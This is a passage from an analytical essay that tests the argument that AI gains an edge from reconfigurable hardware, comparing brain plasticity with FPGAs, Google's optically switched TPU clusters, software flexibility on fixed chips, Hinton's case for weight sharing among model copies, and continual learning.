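These cases weaken the claim that machines can take new sensors but brains can't. Adults can learn to use a new input in days or months. But nearly all the devices rely on an existing sense. The belt uses skin that could have felt something else, and a person using a device that turns images into sound hears less of the room. To increase the total sensory input, engineers would have to implant more electrodes, and even then deliberate behaviour would still be limited to about ten bits per second.

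Implants also benefit from the stability of the maps. When researchers used electrodes to stimulate the hand area of a paralysed man's brain, he felt touches only on his hand. Chris Baker, one of Schone's co-authors, told the University of Cambridge that implants for controlling artificial hands would fail if the hand area had switched to representing the face.

### What stays fixed

Strokes are a severe test of how far a brain can rewire itself, because patients would benefit greatly if healthy tissue could take over from dead tissue. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a permanent blind patch, even though the surrounding cortex is intact and has the right sort of circuits. Even among babies who have a stroke around birth, most grow up with lasting disabilities. Language is a partial exception. Some children who lose the usual language areas on the left go on to speak normally,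 using the matching areas on the right. But the right-side areas take part in language in everyone, and adults who lose the left-side areas recover far less by using them.

Adult monkeys can regain the use of a hand after a stroke in the motor cortex, but this does not prove that neighbouring tissue has changed its job, as researchers once thought. In monkeys that practised a task requiring fine finger movements, the area controlling the fingers did expand into territory that had moved the elbow and shoulder. But monkeys that recovered without practice regained their skill while that area shrank. In a further experiment, two monkeys lost the entire hand region and recovered much of their dexterity. Damaging the premotor areas, which had controlled the hand all along, brought the disability back, whereas silencing what was left of the primary motor cortex did not.

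"Fixed" therefore fairly describes an adult brain's large-scale plan: which areas it has, which distant areas each one connects to, and what general kind of computation each can perform. Early in life, experience and injury can alter that plan more than Makin and Krakauer's title suggests, but only within periods that may last days or years, and the individual can't choose the result. Synapses change within minutes and store most of what a person learns, so "fixed" is the wrong word for them. Bostrom's premise holds for tasks that would need a different large-scale plan. It doesn't apply to ordinary switching between tasks, which needs no rewiring, or to learning a new skill that existing areas can support.

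## How reconfigurable hardware works and where AI uses it

The next premise of the hardware argument is that machines can rearrange their wiring, while an adult brain keeps its large-scale wiring. This is true of some machines. An engineer can change the circuits inside a single FPGA by loading a file, and Google changes the links between thousands of AI chips by tilting mirrors. Most AI, however, runs on chips whose circuits are fixed when they are made.

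### Inside an FPGA

An ordinary chip computes with logic gates, small groups of transistors that each follow one permanent rule, such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". An FPGA uses look-up tables instead. A table with n inputs stores one bit for each of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations, and the inputs act as the address of the bit to output. The table can therefore compute any logical function of its inputs, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains.

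Suppose a particle detector has four layers, and each layer sends a 1 to a four-input table when a particle hits it. Physicists who want to accept only particles that hit all four layers would store these 16 bits, for the inputs 0000 to 1111 in order:

0000 0000 0000 0001

If one layer becomes unreliable, they may prefer to accept any particle that hits at least three. They then rewrite four of the bits:

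0000 0001 0001 0111

The table now holds ones at 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 and 1111. The transistors are the same, but the circuit follows a different rule. The table's sixteen bits can be set to compute any of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, functions. The main vendors' tables have up to six inputs, according to *LUTNet* (2019), and a six-input table can compute any of 2⁶⁴ functions.

Metal wires run between the tables in a grid, with electronic switches where they can join. The configuration file contains the bits that open and close these switches and the bits that fill the tables. To produce the file, an engineer describes the circuit in a specialised language, and software works out what each table should do and which wires should connect them. This can take hours for a large design. *Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019) reports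 that a modern chip can have up to the order of millions of tables. The chip also has blocks of memory and ready-made arithmetic circuits that compute w·x + b, the basic step of an artificial neuron.

The factory lays down every wire, and configuring the chip only selects among them. A neuron can grow a new spine, but an FPGA can't grow a wire. With enough spare wires to choose from, though, selection achieves much the same result and is far quicker. A large data-centre FPGA has a configuration file of about 80 megabytes. A loading port that accepts 32 bits 100 million times a second takes in 400 megabytes a second:

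80 MB ÷ 400 MB/s = 0.2 s

The rat synapses in Bi and Poo's experiment needed a minute of paired spikes to change their strength, 300 times as long.

Engineers can also reload one region of an FPGA while the rest keeps working. *FPGA-based Accelerators of Deep Learning Networks for Learning and Classification* (2019) suggests loading a neural network's next layer while the current one runs. Reloading a tenth of the chip would take about 20 milliseconds. If the current layer spends a microsecond on each image, it must process 20,000 images before the next layer is ready, so the method suits large batches but not machines that must respond to one image at a time. *Ferroelectric FET based Context-Switching FPGA Enabling Dynamic Reconfiguration* (2022) proposes a chip that holds two configurations at once and switches between them, which would remove the wait when the second is already loaded.

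### The price of flexibility

A four-input table needs 16 memory cells and a selector to do what a gate does with a few transistors, and every routing switch slows the signal a little. To measure this overhead, Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, built the same test circuits on an FPGA and as ASICs, using the same generation of manufacturing technology for both. Circuits that used only tables and one-bit stores took up 35 times as much silicon on the FPGA, were three to four times slower, and used about 14 times as much power for switching. When circuits could use the ready-made memory and arithmetic blocks, the area ratio fell to 18, and they estimated that heavy use of such blocks might bring it below five.

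In these tests, an ASIC therefore did roughly 50 to 140 times as much work per square millimetre. The measurements are almost 20 years old, and the gap is probably smaller now for neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications that the ready-made blocks can do. Those blocks save silicon but are less flexible, because a multiplier can't be reconfigured as another circuit.

FPGAs still make sense for buyers who need few chips. Developing a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). If each FPGA cost $1,000 more than the equivalent ASIC, a buyer would need at least 30,000 chips for the ASIC to be cheaper overall. The collider trigger needs far fewer chips, and physicists keep changing its rules for selecting collisions.

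It also needs answers within microseconds, which is the other main reason to use an FPGA. A GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that runs most AI, fetches its instructions and data from memory and works best on large batches. On an FPGA, engineers can lay out the layers of a small network one after another as circuits, so data flow straight through. This lets the trigger's learned filter finish in 50 nanoseconds. The network has to be small enough to fit on the chip, which rules out large language models.

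### Switching light between chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the links between them matter as well as the circuits inside. Most data centres use packet switches, which read the address on each packet of data and forward it. An optical circuit switch uses two tiny mirrors to reflect light from an incoming fibre into an outgoing one, without reading the data. Tilting the mirrors sends the light into a different fibre. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's version, which has 136 ports on each side. A well-designed circuit needs only tens of milliwatts to control each mirror, and because a mirror reflects fast and slow signals alike, the switch can outlast several generations of the equipment around it.

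Google uses these switches to join its TPUs (tensor processing units), chips it designs for neural networks. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, explain how 48 switches connect 4,096 of them. Each rack holds a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips with permanent electrical links. Sixteen optical links leave each of the cube's six faces, and links from opposite faces go to the same switch:

6 × 16 ÷ 2 = 48 switches

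Google can turn mirrors to join any of the 64 cubes into a larger block and connect the block's opposite faces, so that a message leaving one side re-enters on the other. Engineers call this arrangement a torus. A user who wants 512 chips can request an 8 × 8 × 8 cube, which suits programs where every chip exchanges data with every other. A long 4 × 4 × 32 block may be better if each group of chips handles a few layers of the neural network and passes its results to the next group.

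In *Resiliency at Scale*, Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024) report that when a job starts, a scheduling program picks free cubes, a second program turns the mirrors, and the machines run a health check before training begins. The mirrors move in milliseconds, but rearranging a whole torus takes about ten seconds. The links then normally stay unchanged until the job ends or a part fails.

### What Google gained

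Google introduced the switches mainly to cope with size and breakdowns. A job on 3,072 chips needs 768 host computers, the machines that each control four TPUs. If every host works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 768 particular hosts all work at once is

0.99⁷⁶⁸ ≈ 0.0004

A cube has only 16 hosts, so all 16 are working 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). On average, about 54 of the 64 cubes are usable. The job needs 48, and the switches can join any 48, so it can nearly always run. Zu and colleagues report that their supercomputers reached 99.98% availability and that hardware failures affected about 1% of training jobs.

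The gains in speed were a secondary benefit. Jouppi and colleagues searched for better ways to run two language models on 512 chips. For one, they changed the block from 4 × 8 × 16 to 8 × 8 × 8 and trained 2.3 times as fast as with a novice's settings. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, they made the opposite change and ran it 1.2 times as fast as with an expert's settings. In both cases they also changed how the software divided the model among the chips, so the gains can't be attributed to the new links alone. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) reports gains of up to 3.3 times over a fixed network, depending on the model.

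A cleaner test changed only the links, connecting some cubes at shifted positions to form a "twisted" torus, which shortens the longest routes. When every chip sent data to every other, twisting raised the amount delivered per second by 63% on 128 chips and by 31% on 256. Users chose a twisted torus for 28% of the jobs in a one-day sample from 2022. Another 29% of jobs were too small to fill one cube, so they did not need the optical switches.

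The benefit of optical switches depends on the alternative, since packet switches can already send data anywhere over fixed cables. Jouppi and colleagues simulated a network that used InfiniBand, a common type of packet switch, between groups of eight TPUs. Some exchanges took up to 2.4 times as long as with optical switches, but communication is only part of training, and they thought the whole job might slow by as little as 10%. Google's optical switches made up less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

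### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Google has kept the design in TPU 8t, the training version of its eighth-generation chip. A TPU 8t system joins 9,600 chips in a torus, and the optical switches reconfigure it around failures without human help, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Google changed the pattern of links for TPU 8i, the version for running trained models. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach the farthest chip. The new pattern needs at most seven, according to Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*. It connects groups of 32 chips by copper cable and joins 36 such groups through optical circuit switches.

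Few other companies have followed Google in using optical switches to link AI chips. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* says that linking more than 1,000 chips this way is probably unique to Google so far. Morgan (2026) notes in *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has hardwired the links inside its rack-sized systems. Between racks, the standard design is a fat tree, a fixed hierarchy of packet switches with higher-capacity connections towards the top, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026).

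Optical parts alone do not make a network reconfigurable. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) describes a new cluster in Quebec whose switches have built-in optics. Converting signals to light beside the switching chip saves power, but the switches still forward packets over fixed cables.

Several research groups want to change the links during training, because a model's communication pattern shifts many times within each step. *ACOS* (2026) proposes giving every chip a cheap switch that selects among a few ready-made networks. The main obstacle is the switching delay, which Liang, Qiao and Lin (2026) warn in *Scheduling Parallel Optical Circuit Switches for AI Training* can significantly slow data exchanges. Suppose a training step takes one second and the links change 200 times during it. According to Urata and colleagues, commercial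 switches take 10 to 20 milliseconds per change. At 15 milliseconds, the changes would add three seconds and quadruple the length of the step. Morgan expects a switch from the start-up Salience Labs to take less than 0.3 milliseconds, which would add less than 6% to the step.

Laboratory systems are still small. In *RADICAL*, George, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected four GPU servers through a switch on a silicon chip and used them to train six small language models for more than five hours.

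### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons that send spikes. In Intel's Loihi 2, the connections that serve as synapses are entries in a table. Each spike travels as a small packet over a permanent grid of wires to the addresses listed in the table. Rewriting an entry changes the connection, and the chip can automatically adjust connection strengths according to the timing of spikes, much as Bi and Poo's neurons did.

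Other experimental chips store the strength of each connection in the chip's material. A voltage pulse changes how easily current flows through a tiny device where two wires cross. Setting the device to conduct almost no current effectively removes the connection, but the chip can only use crossings that were built in at the factory. No leading AI model runs on chips of either kind.

### What leading AI runs on

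GPUs and TPUs dominate the training and use of large models. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that more than 90% of Google's training ran on TPUs, and Vahdat says TPUs have powered Google's Gemini models for years. Anthropic is also a major customer, and The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement with Google will grow to 3.5 gigawatts of computing in 2027. But the chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes Google as a challenger to Nvidia, so reconfigurable links probably serve a minority of AI computing.

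Reconfigurable circuits' share of AI computing is close to zero. No leading developer is known to train its models on FPGAs. Microsoft came closest to large-scale use when it ran neural networks for Bing search on FPGAs in the late 2010s. In 2023 it announced Maia, an AI chip with fixed circuits.

Google made a similar choice when training models and running them began to place different demands on hardware. It built two fixed chips, one for each job, instead of a single chip that could change its circuits to suit either. Vahdat says each chip can do both jobs but is more efficient at its own.

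### The hardware lottery

Relying on fixed chips may hold back good research ideas that don't suit them, an effect that speed tests don't show. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time passed data through one narrow channel and were bad at the huge matrix multiplications that networks need. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

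Hooker worries that the same thing is happening to the rivals of today's networks. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, were meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs, which are built mainly for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

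The argument is hard to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks may have been a weaker idea. Google's records also show that work on fixed chips can shift quickly to a new method. In July 2016 its TPUs ran no transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, because nobody had published the design yet. By October 2022 transformers made up 57% of training on TPU v4. Recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time, made up 29% of the work in 2016, when TPUs only ran trained models, and 2% of the training in 2022.

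These figures could also support Hooker's argument. Transformers spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications, which suit the chips, while recurrent networks must finish each step before starting the next. So the figures show that fixed chips can run new methods, but not that they run every method equally well.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that research and hardware influence each other, since researchers who write algorithms for chips that are not yet on sale help create a market for them. Chip designers do respond to demand. For example, Google added special circuits to its TPUs for the large look-up tables in its recommendation systems. These circuits take up 5% of the chip, and the systems run five to seven times faster than they do with the tables stored in ordinary processors' memory. But recommendations already earned Google a great deal of money, and an untested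 idea has no such revenue to justify new circuits.

Hooker mentions FPGAs, a type of reconfigurable chip, as a possible remedy, but she says that programming even simple algorithms on them is painful and slow. Running a new idea on an FPGA would also be an unfair test if its rivals ran on chips several times more efficient. The idea could lose because of its hardware, as capsule networks may have.

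### How long a new chip takes

A company can also adapt its hardware by designing a new chip. Each design takes two to three years, which is slower than most changes in a brain, and the designers have to guess what models will need by the time the chip is ready. Hooker cites an estimate that new hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years, which discourages companies from investing in unproven methods.

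AI already helps with some chip design work. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a learning program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that AI reduced the power use of TPU 8t and saved area on both eighth-generation chips. These improvements don't show that the whole design took less time. Engineers still have to check the design, and a factory needs months to make the first chips.

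If AI cut the design work from two years to two months, a company could have a new fixed chip within about half a year. That would weaken the case for FPGAs in jobs that change every year or so, because each new job could have its own efficient chip. Faster design would not help with jobs that change every day.

### Bostrom's claim and existing machines

AI Impacts quotes Bostrom as writing only that a machine "might have reconfigurable hardware". Taken literally, this was already true in 2014, because FPGAs had been on sale for decades. In 2026, it is partly true of leading AI models trained on Google's TPUs and barely true of those trained on Nvidia's standard systems.

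Even TPUs adapt less than his wording suggests. People or scheduling software choose the links, usually once per job, and they can't move units smaller than a block of 64 chips. The speed gains from reconfiguring are also not clearly larger than those from replacing the chips. Changing links and settings together made training 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast in Jouppi and colleagues' two examples, while TPU v4 was 2.1 times as fast as the fixed design it replaced.

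A TPU cluster can redirect its long-range links in milliseconds, but the circuits inside its chips never change. This is almost the reverse of an adult brain, which keeps its long-range fibres and changes its local synapses. When a model running on these chips learns something new or switches tasks, the change has to come from its program, weights or input.

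## How much flexibility software gives on fixed hardware

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that one machine with fixed parts can do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of that machine and enough memory. An ordinary processor is a practical version of Turing's machine, so it can compute anything that a rewired circuit can. The last premise of the argument from hardware therefore has to rest on speed and energy.

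A program can imitate an FPGA by storing the contents of every look-up table and a list of which tables feed which. It works through the list one table at a time, then starts again for the next clock tick. For an FPGA with a million tables, a processor core that executes four billion instructions a second and needs ten per table would take 2.5 milliseconds per tick. At 300 million ticks a second, the FPGA itself takes about 3 nanoseconds, so the program would produce the same output about 750,000 times more slowly.

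Programmers rarely incur this penalty, because they write code for the task rather than the circuit. For the four-layer detector, a program can count the layers that sent a signal and compare the count with a threshold. Changing the rule from four layers to three means changing one number in memory, and the check takes about a nanosecond.

Software can still run too slowly to be useful. The first level of the CMS trigger has about four microseconds to make its selection, and the core could execute only 16,000 instructions in that time. Software also cannot add input pins to a chip, so a new sensor or a faster link may need new hardware.

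### What can change on an unchanged chip

Loading a different model is quick. The 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 takes up 62 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Over a link that carries 64 gigabytes a second, a chip can copy it from the host computer's memory in about a second. Training takes far longer. If 50,000 chips each manage 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations lasts

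10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ s

or about 23 days, not counting the months of preparation and testing.

| Change | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Switching to another program in memory | microseconds |
| Giving a model a new instruction | under a second |
| Loading another model's weights | seconds |
| Training a model further on a narrow task | hours to days |
| Training a leading model from scratch | weeks to months |

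An operator can also put more chips to work on a hard problem. The simplest way is to let many copies of a model try it independently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.02, a hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one correct answer from 2% to 87%. This helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a proof checker. The formula also assumes the attempts are independent, but copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes.

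Longer reasoning is another way to use the extra computing. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the largest amount of computing they used on any task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. He thinks the second kind is more recent and that AI companies are still learning to exploit it, through better handling of long inputs and larger teams of agents. Both kinds let a machine divert processing power to where it is needed, an ability Yudkowsky found missing in brains. A person stuck on a crossword can't reassign neurons from the areas that control walking or use another person's neurons.

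### Hinton's argument

This flexibility depends on keeping software separate from hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that this separation requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, because every chip must behave exactly like every other chip of its type. But it lets the same model run on physically different machines. Hinton calls such a model immortal because its weights can outlast any computer that runs it.

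The alternative is to let a network learn to use whatever physical device it happens to have. An analogue circuit can represent each input as a voltage V and each weight as a conductance G, a measure of how easily current flows. The currents then add up where the wires meet:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

An analogue circuit can produce an artificial neuron's weighted sum without doing any arithmetic. A digital chip that multiplies two eight-bit numbers needs on the order of 64 one-bit steps for each term in the sum, and it must drive every transistor hard enough that no 0 is read as a 1. The brain, which is largely analogue, runs on about 20 watts, while a single leading AI chip uses around 1,000.

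However, no two analogue circuits are quite alike, so weights that work in one will not work in another, and what a network has learned is lost when its device breaks. Hinton calls this mortal computation. A younger device can learn by imitating the older one's outputs, but he describes this as slow and painful. There is also no good way to train the device. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding how much each weight contributed to an error, needs an accurate description of what every unit computed, which nobody has for a circuit with unknown quirks. According to Hinton, backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

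A 1996 experiment shows how a configuration for reconfigurable hardware can come to depend on the particular piece of hardware it was developed on. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used an automatic search to evolve a circuit on a small corner of an FPGA, a type of reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one without a clock, the signal that normally keeps a chip's parts in step. The search found a working circuit that used surprisingly few cells. Some of them had no connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them, so it was probably using electrical effects that an engineer would try to suppress. It also worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

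FPGAs in normal use don't have this problem, because an engineer can load the same file onto any number of identical chips. But the more closely a machine adapts to its own hardware, the harder it becomes to copy. A machine that took the flexibility Bostrom describes far enough would lose the ability to be easily copied, which Hinton considers more important.

### How much the copies share

That advantage is pooled learning. Each of n copies of a model studies different data and works out how it would like to change its weights. All of them then apply the average:

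w_new = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

If copies of a model study different data and average the changes to their connection weights after every step, the result is the same as if one model had studied all the data. Developers already train every large model this way. People can't combine what they learn like this, because no two brains have matching connections to average.

People have to use sentences instead. Hinton gave a simplified account of how this works in an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). A listener predicts each word and adjusts connections when the prediction fails, so the listener learns little from "fish and chips" and more from "fish and cucumber". In Shannon's terms, a word with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. If "chips" has a probability of one half, it carries 1 bit, and if "cucumber" has a probability of one in a thousand, it carries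 about 10.

Hinton's figures for the difference vary from talk to talk. In remarks collected in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes, he says a sentence carries a few hundred bits at most, while models can exchange trillions of bits a second, which makes them billions of times better at sharing. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. In a lecture summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and our future*, he compares a billion bits with 100 bits, a ratio of ten million. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he writes "millions of times more efficient".

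These comparisons measure one side by message size and the other by information content. The trillion bits are closer to a raw bit rate, and most of them are redundant. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues compressed the weight changes exchanged in training by a factor of 270 to 600 without making the trained networks less accurate.

The text each copy reads sets an even lower limit on the information it can share. Suppose each copy reads 10,000 tokens between exchanges. At about four characters per token and Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character, that is about 40,000 bits. Processing the text can't add information about the world, so the copy's weight changes can't contain more than 40,000 bits of new information, however many numbers it takes to record the changes. The copies could send each other the text instead, but each would then have to process all of it, which they avoid by averaging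 the weight changes.

A fairer measure of the advantage is therefore the time saved. With a thousand copies, each exchange gives every copy the benefit of 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 500 hours to read them. A well-connected cluster can finish the exchange in about a second, which is more than a million times faster, and the gain grows with the number of copies. Hinton's lower figures still hold after this correction, but for a different reason from the one he gives.

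### Objections to Hinton's argument

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, responded to Hinton in a 2023 blog post. One of his objections is that digital networks seem to learn less from each example than brains do. If so, some of the benefit of sharing only makes up for poor learning. Hinton's claim that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person allows a rough estimate of how much. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens is about 200,000 times larger than the number of words a twenty-year-old has heard. If the model knows 5,000 times as much as that person, it has learned a fortieth as much per word, and sharing has more than made up for the difference.

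The same thing happened with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, which Knoche mentions in the post that prompted his exchange with Byrnes. A person can become competitive in well under a year. AlphaStar first imitated about 18 years of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. The final training took 44 days, so the copies together played as much as 110,000 people would by playing nonstop for that time. AlphaStar learned far less from each game than a person does, but it still reached the top rank of players.

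Pooling, however, depends on having plenty of data to divide among the copies. A simulator can supply any number of StarCraft games, but when a hospital sees its first case of a new disease, a thousand copies have only one patient to study, and the advantage goes to the learner that gets the most from a single example. A commenter on Knoche's post adds that people look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a model in basic training studies text that others wrote. He expects AI companies to move towards the human method.

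The copies must also stay similar for averaging their weights to work. Two networks trained separately can do the same job with their units in a different order, so averaging their weights would produce nonsense. Claude and Gemini can't be merged by averaging, and neither can two people's brains. One model can learn from the other only by imitating its outputs, as a mortal computer would.

People have partly overcome mortality too. An author writes a book once, and a million people can read it, long after the author has died. But each reader has to do the work of learning from it, which copying a model's weights avoids. Skills that are hard to describe, such as a surgeon's touch, are also hard to pass on in print.

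### One instruction and no new wiring

People can take up an unfamiliar task quickly even though their brains rewire slowly. Someone who hears "press the left button for red shapes unless they are square" can usually do it correctly on the first attempt. In psychology experiments, people who alternate between two familiar tasks lose a few tenths of a second at each switch, about as long as a large FPGA takes to load a new configuration.

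The mathematics of networks shows how fixed connections can do different jobs. In a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other, the activity x at one moment determines the activity at the next:

x(t + 1) = f(W x(t) + U u(t) + c)

Here u is the input from the senses, W and U are fixed connection strengths, and c is a steady signal that represents the current task. Suppose f passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One unit receives the motion of an object, another its colour, both on a scale from 0 to 5, and a third unit adds up their outputs. If c is 0 for the motion unit and −10 for the colour unit, the total depends only on motion. Swapping the two values makes it depend only on colour, without changing any connection.

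Brains seem to use a subtler version. In 2013 Valerio Mante and colleagues showed two monkeys a cloud of coloured, moving dots, with a cue for whether to judge the colour or the direction of motion. They found that both signals reached the prefrontal cortex whichever task the monkey was doing, unlike in the simple example, where the irrelevant signal is blocked. Many of the same neurons carried both signals, but only the relevant one then pushed the activity towards one choice or the other. The researchers also trained an artificial recurrent network on the same two tasks. When they tested it with its weights fixed, it behaved in much the same way.

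Later work suggests that brains assemble tasks from reusable parts. Sina Tafazoli and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys on three related tasks, each of which involved judging either the colour or the shape of an object and answering with one of two sets of eye movements. The prefrontal cortex used the same pattern of activity for colour in both tasks that required judging it, and tasks with the same set of eye movements also shared a pattern for those movements. The monkeys had to work out from their rewards which task applied, and the relevant patterns grew stronger as they did so.

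Reusable parts would explain how people can follow an instruction they have never heard before. Reidar Riveland and Alexandre Pouget tested this idea in 2024 with a recurrent network that received written instructions through a language model. They trained it on most of a set of 50 simple tasks and held back the rest. Given instructions for a task they had not been trained on, the best versions of the network got 83% of trials right on average, with no change to their weights. The result shows that a network with fixed connections can follow new instructions, but it doesn't show that brains do it the same way.

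Synapses probably do change somewhat during every task. Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* profile of Hinton, which Scanlan annotated for Nieman Storyboard, describes connections that strengthen or fade with every thought. Synapses that have just been active can also become stronger for about a second, and some neuroscientists think the brain uses this to hold an instruction in mind. These changes fade by themselves and do not need new fibres. Language models are similarly flexible, since a prompt changes what a model does without changing its weights. Neither brains nor language models need rewiring for this kind of task switching, so a reconfigurable circuit would add little.

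Both people and AI models are limited in what they can learn from instructions alone. Nobody learns to juggle just by reading a clear explanation, because the skill depends on changes to synapses that come from practice. A model that lacks a skill may likewise need more training.

### Frozen weights

Brains have a clearer advantage in continual learning. A person's synapses keep changing throughout life, but most models stop learning when their developer releases them. Whatever a user teaches a model stays in its context window or in notes it can read later. The millions of copies in use don't average what they have learned from their conversations, so the pooling Hinton describes happens mainly in training. Byrnes lists continual learning first among the ways brains differ from language models.

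Notes in a model's context window are a limited substitute for learning. At 4 bits per token, a full window of a million tokens holds about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, and the model has to reread it for each new job. A mechanic who could keep only written notes would know which part failed last week but wouldn't get any better at hearing when an engine is about to fail.

Developers have several reasons to freeze the weights. The oldest is catastrophic forgetting, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and learning the second set of sums quickly destroyed its knowledge of the first. The same weights store many facts, so a change that suits new data can ruin old ones. Keeping a separate version of the model for each user would also take a lot of storage. If a leading model has 5 trillion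 weights, as Patel guesses, each version would take up 5 terabytes at one byte per weight. And a developer that tests a model for safety before release would have to keep testing it if it kept changing.

Brains may avoid the worst of the forgetting by learning in two stages. According to a widely held theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex later, often during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually among older memories. Byrnes points out in a related argument that replay has a drawback, because someone replaying a memory isn't attending to what is in front of them.

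Research in 2025 reduced forgetting without eliminating it. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a small language model new facts and measured how much general knowledge it lost. Ordinary training on the facts cut its score on a standard set of trivia questions by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, cut it by 71%. The team then gave the model a large bank of memory slots, with each input using only a few. They updated only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned as many facts, and its score fell by 11%.

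In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a way for a model to teach itself. One copy gets worked examples in its prompt, and a second copy, without the examples, is trained to give the same answers. This permanently stores in the weights an ability that the model previously had only while the examples were in its context window. Because the training answers stay close to what the model would have written, the model can learn several skills in turn with little loss of the earlier ones.

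A few products already learn after release. In September 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor reported that it was retraining its edit-suggestion model on whether users accepted the edits, and releasing new versions several times a day. This is the kind of pooled learning Hinton describes, applied to people's daily work. But the model does one narrow job, and each accepted or rejected edit provides a clear training signal that most conversations lack.

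Developers of general models mostly replace the weights instead of updating them during use. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists new Claude models in April, June, August and September of 2026. A user who keeps choosing the latest version therefore gets new weights every month or two, while a synapse can change in minutes. The new weights may contain much general knowledge but nothing that user taught the old ones. Reconfigurable circuits would not solve this, because the difficulty is deciding what weights to write, and digital chips can already rewrite them as fast as memory allows.

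### Where recent progress has come from

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This suggests that fixed chips have not been holding AI back, since capabilities would then have grown mainly when the hardware improved. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outside estimates had assumed.

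Part of his evidence comes from models that started out almost equally good at predicting text but ended up with very different benchmark scores. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same prediction error after basic training but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than any of them but scored only 137. The main difference was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time developers turned to this method.

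Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power, so these scores don't separate the effect of better methods from that of more chips. Anthropic has not said how much each technique contributed, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 notes in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments and produce training data.

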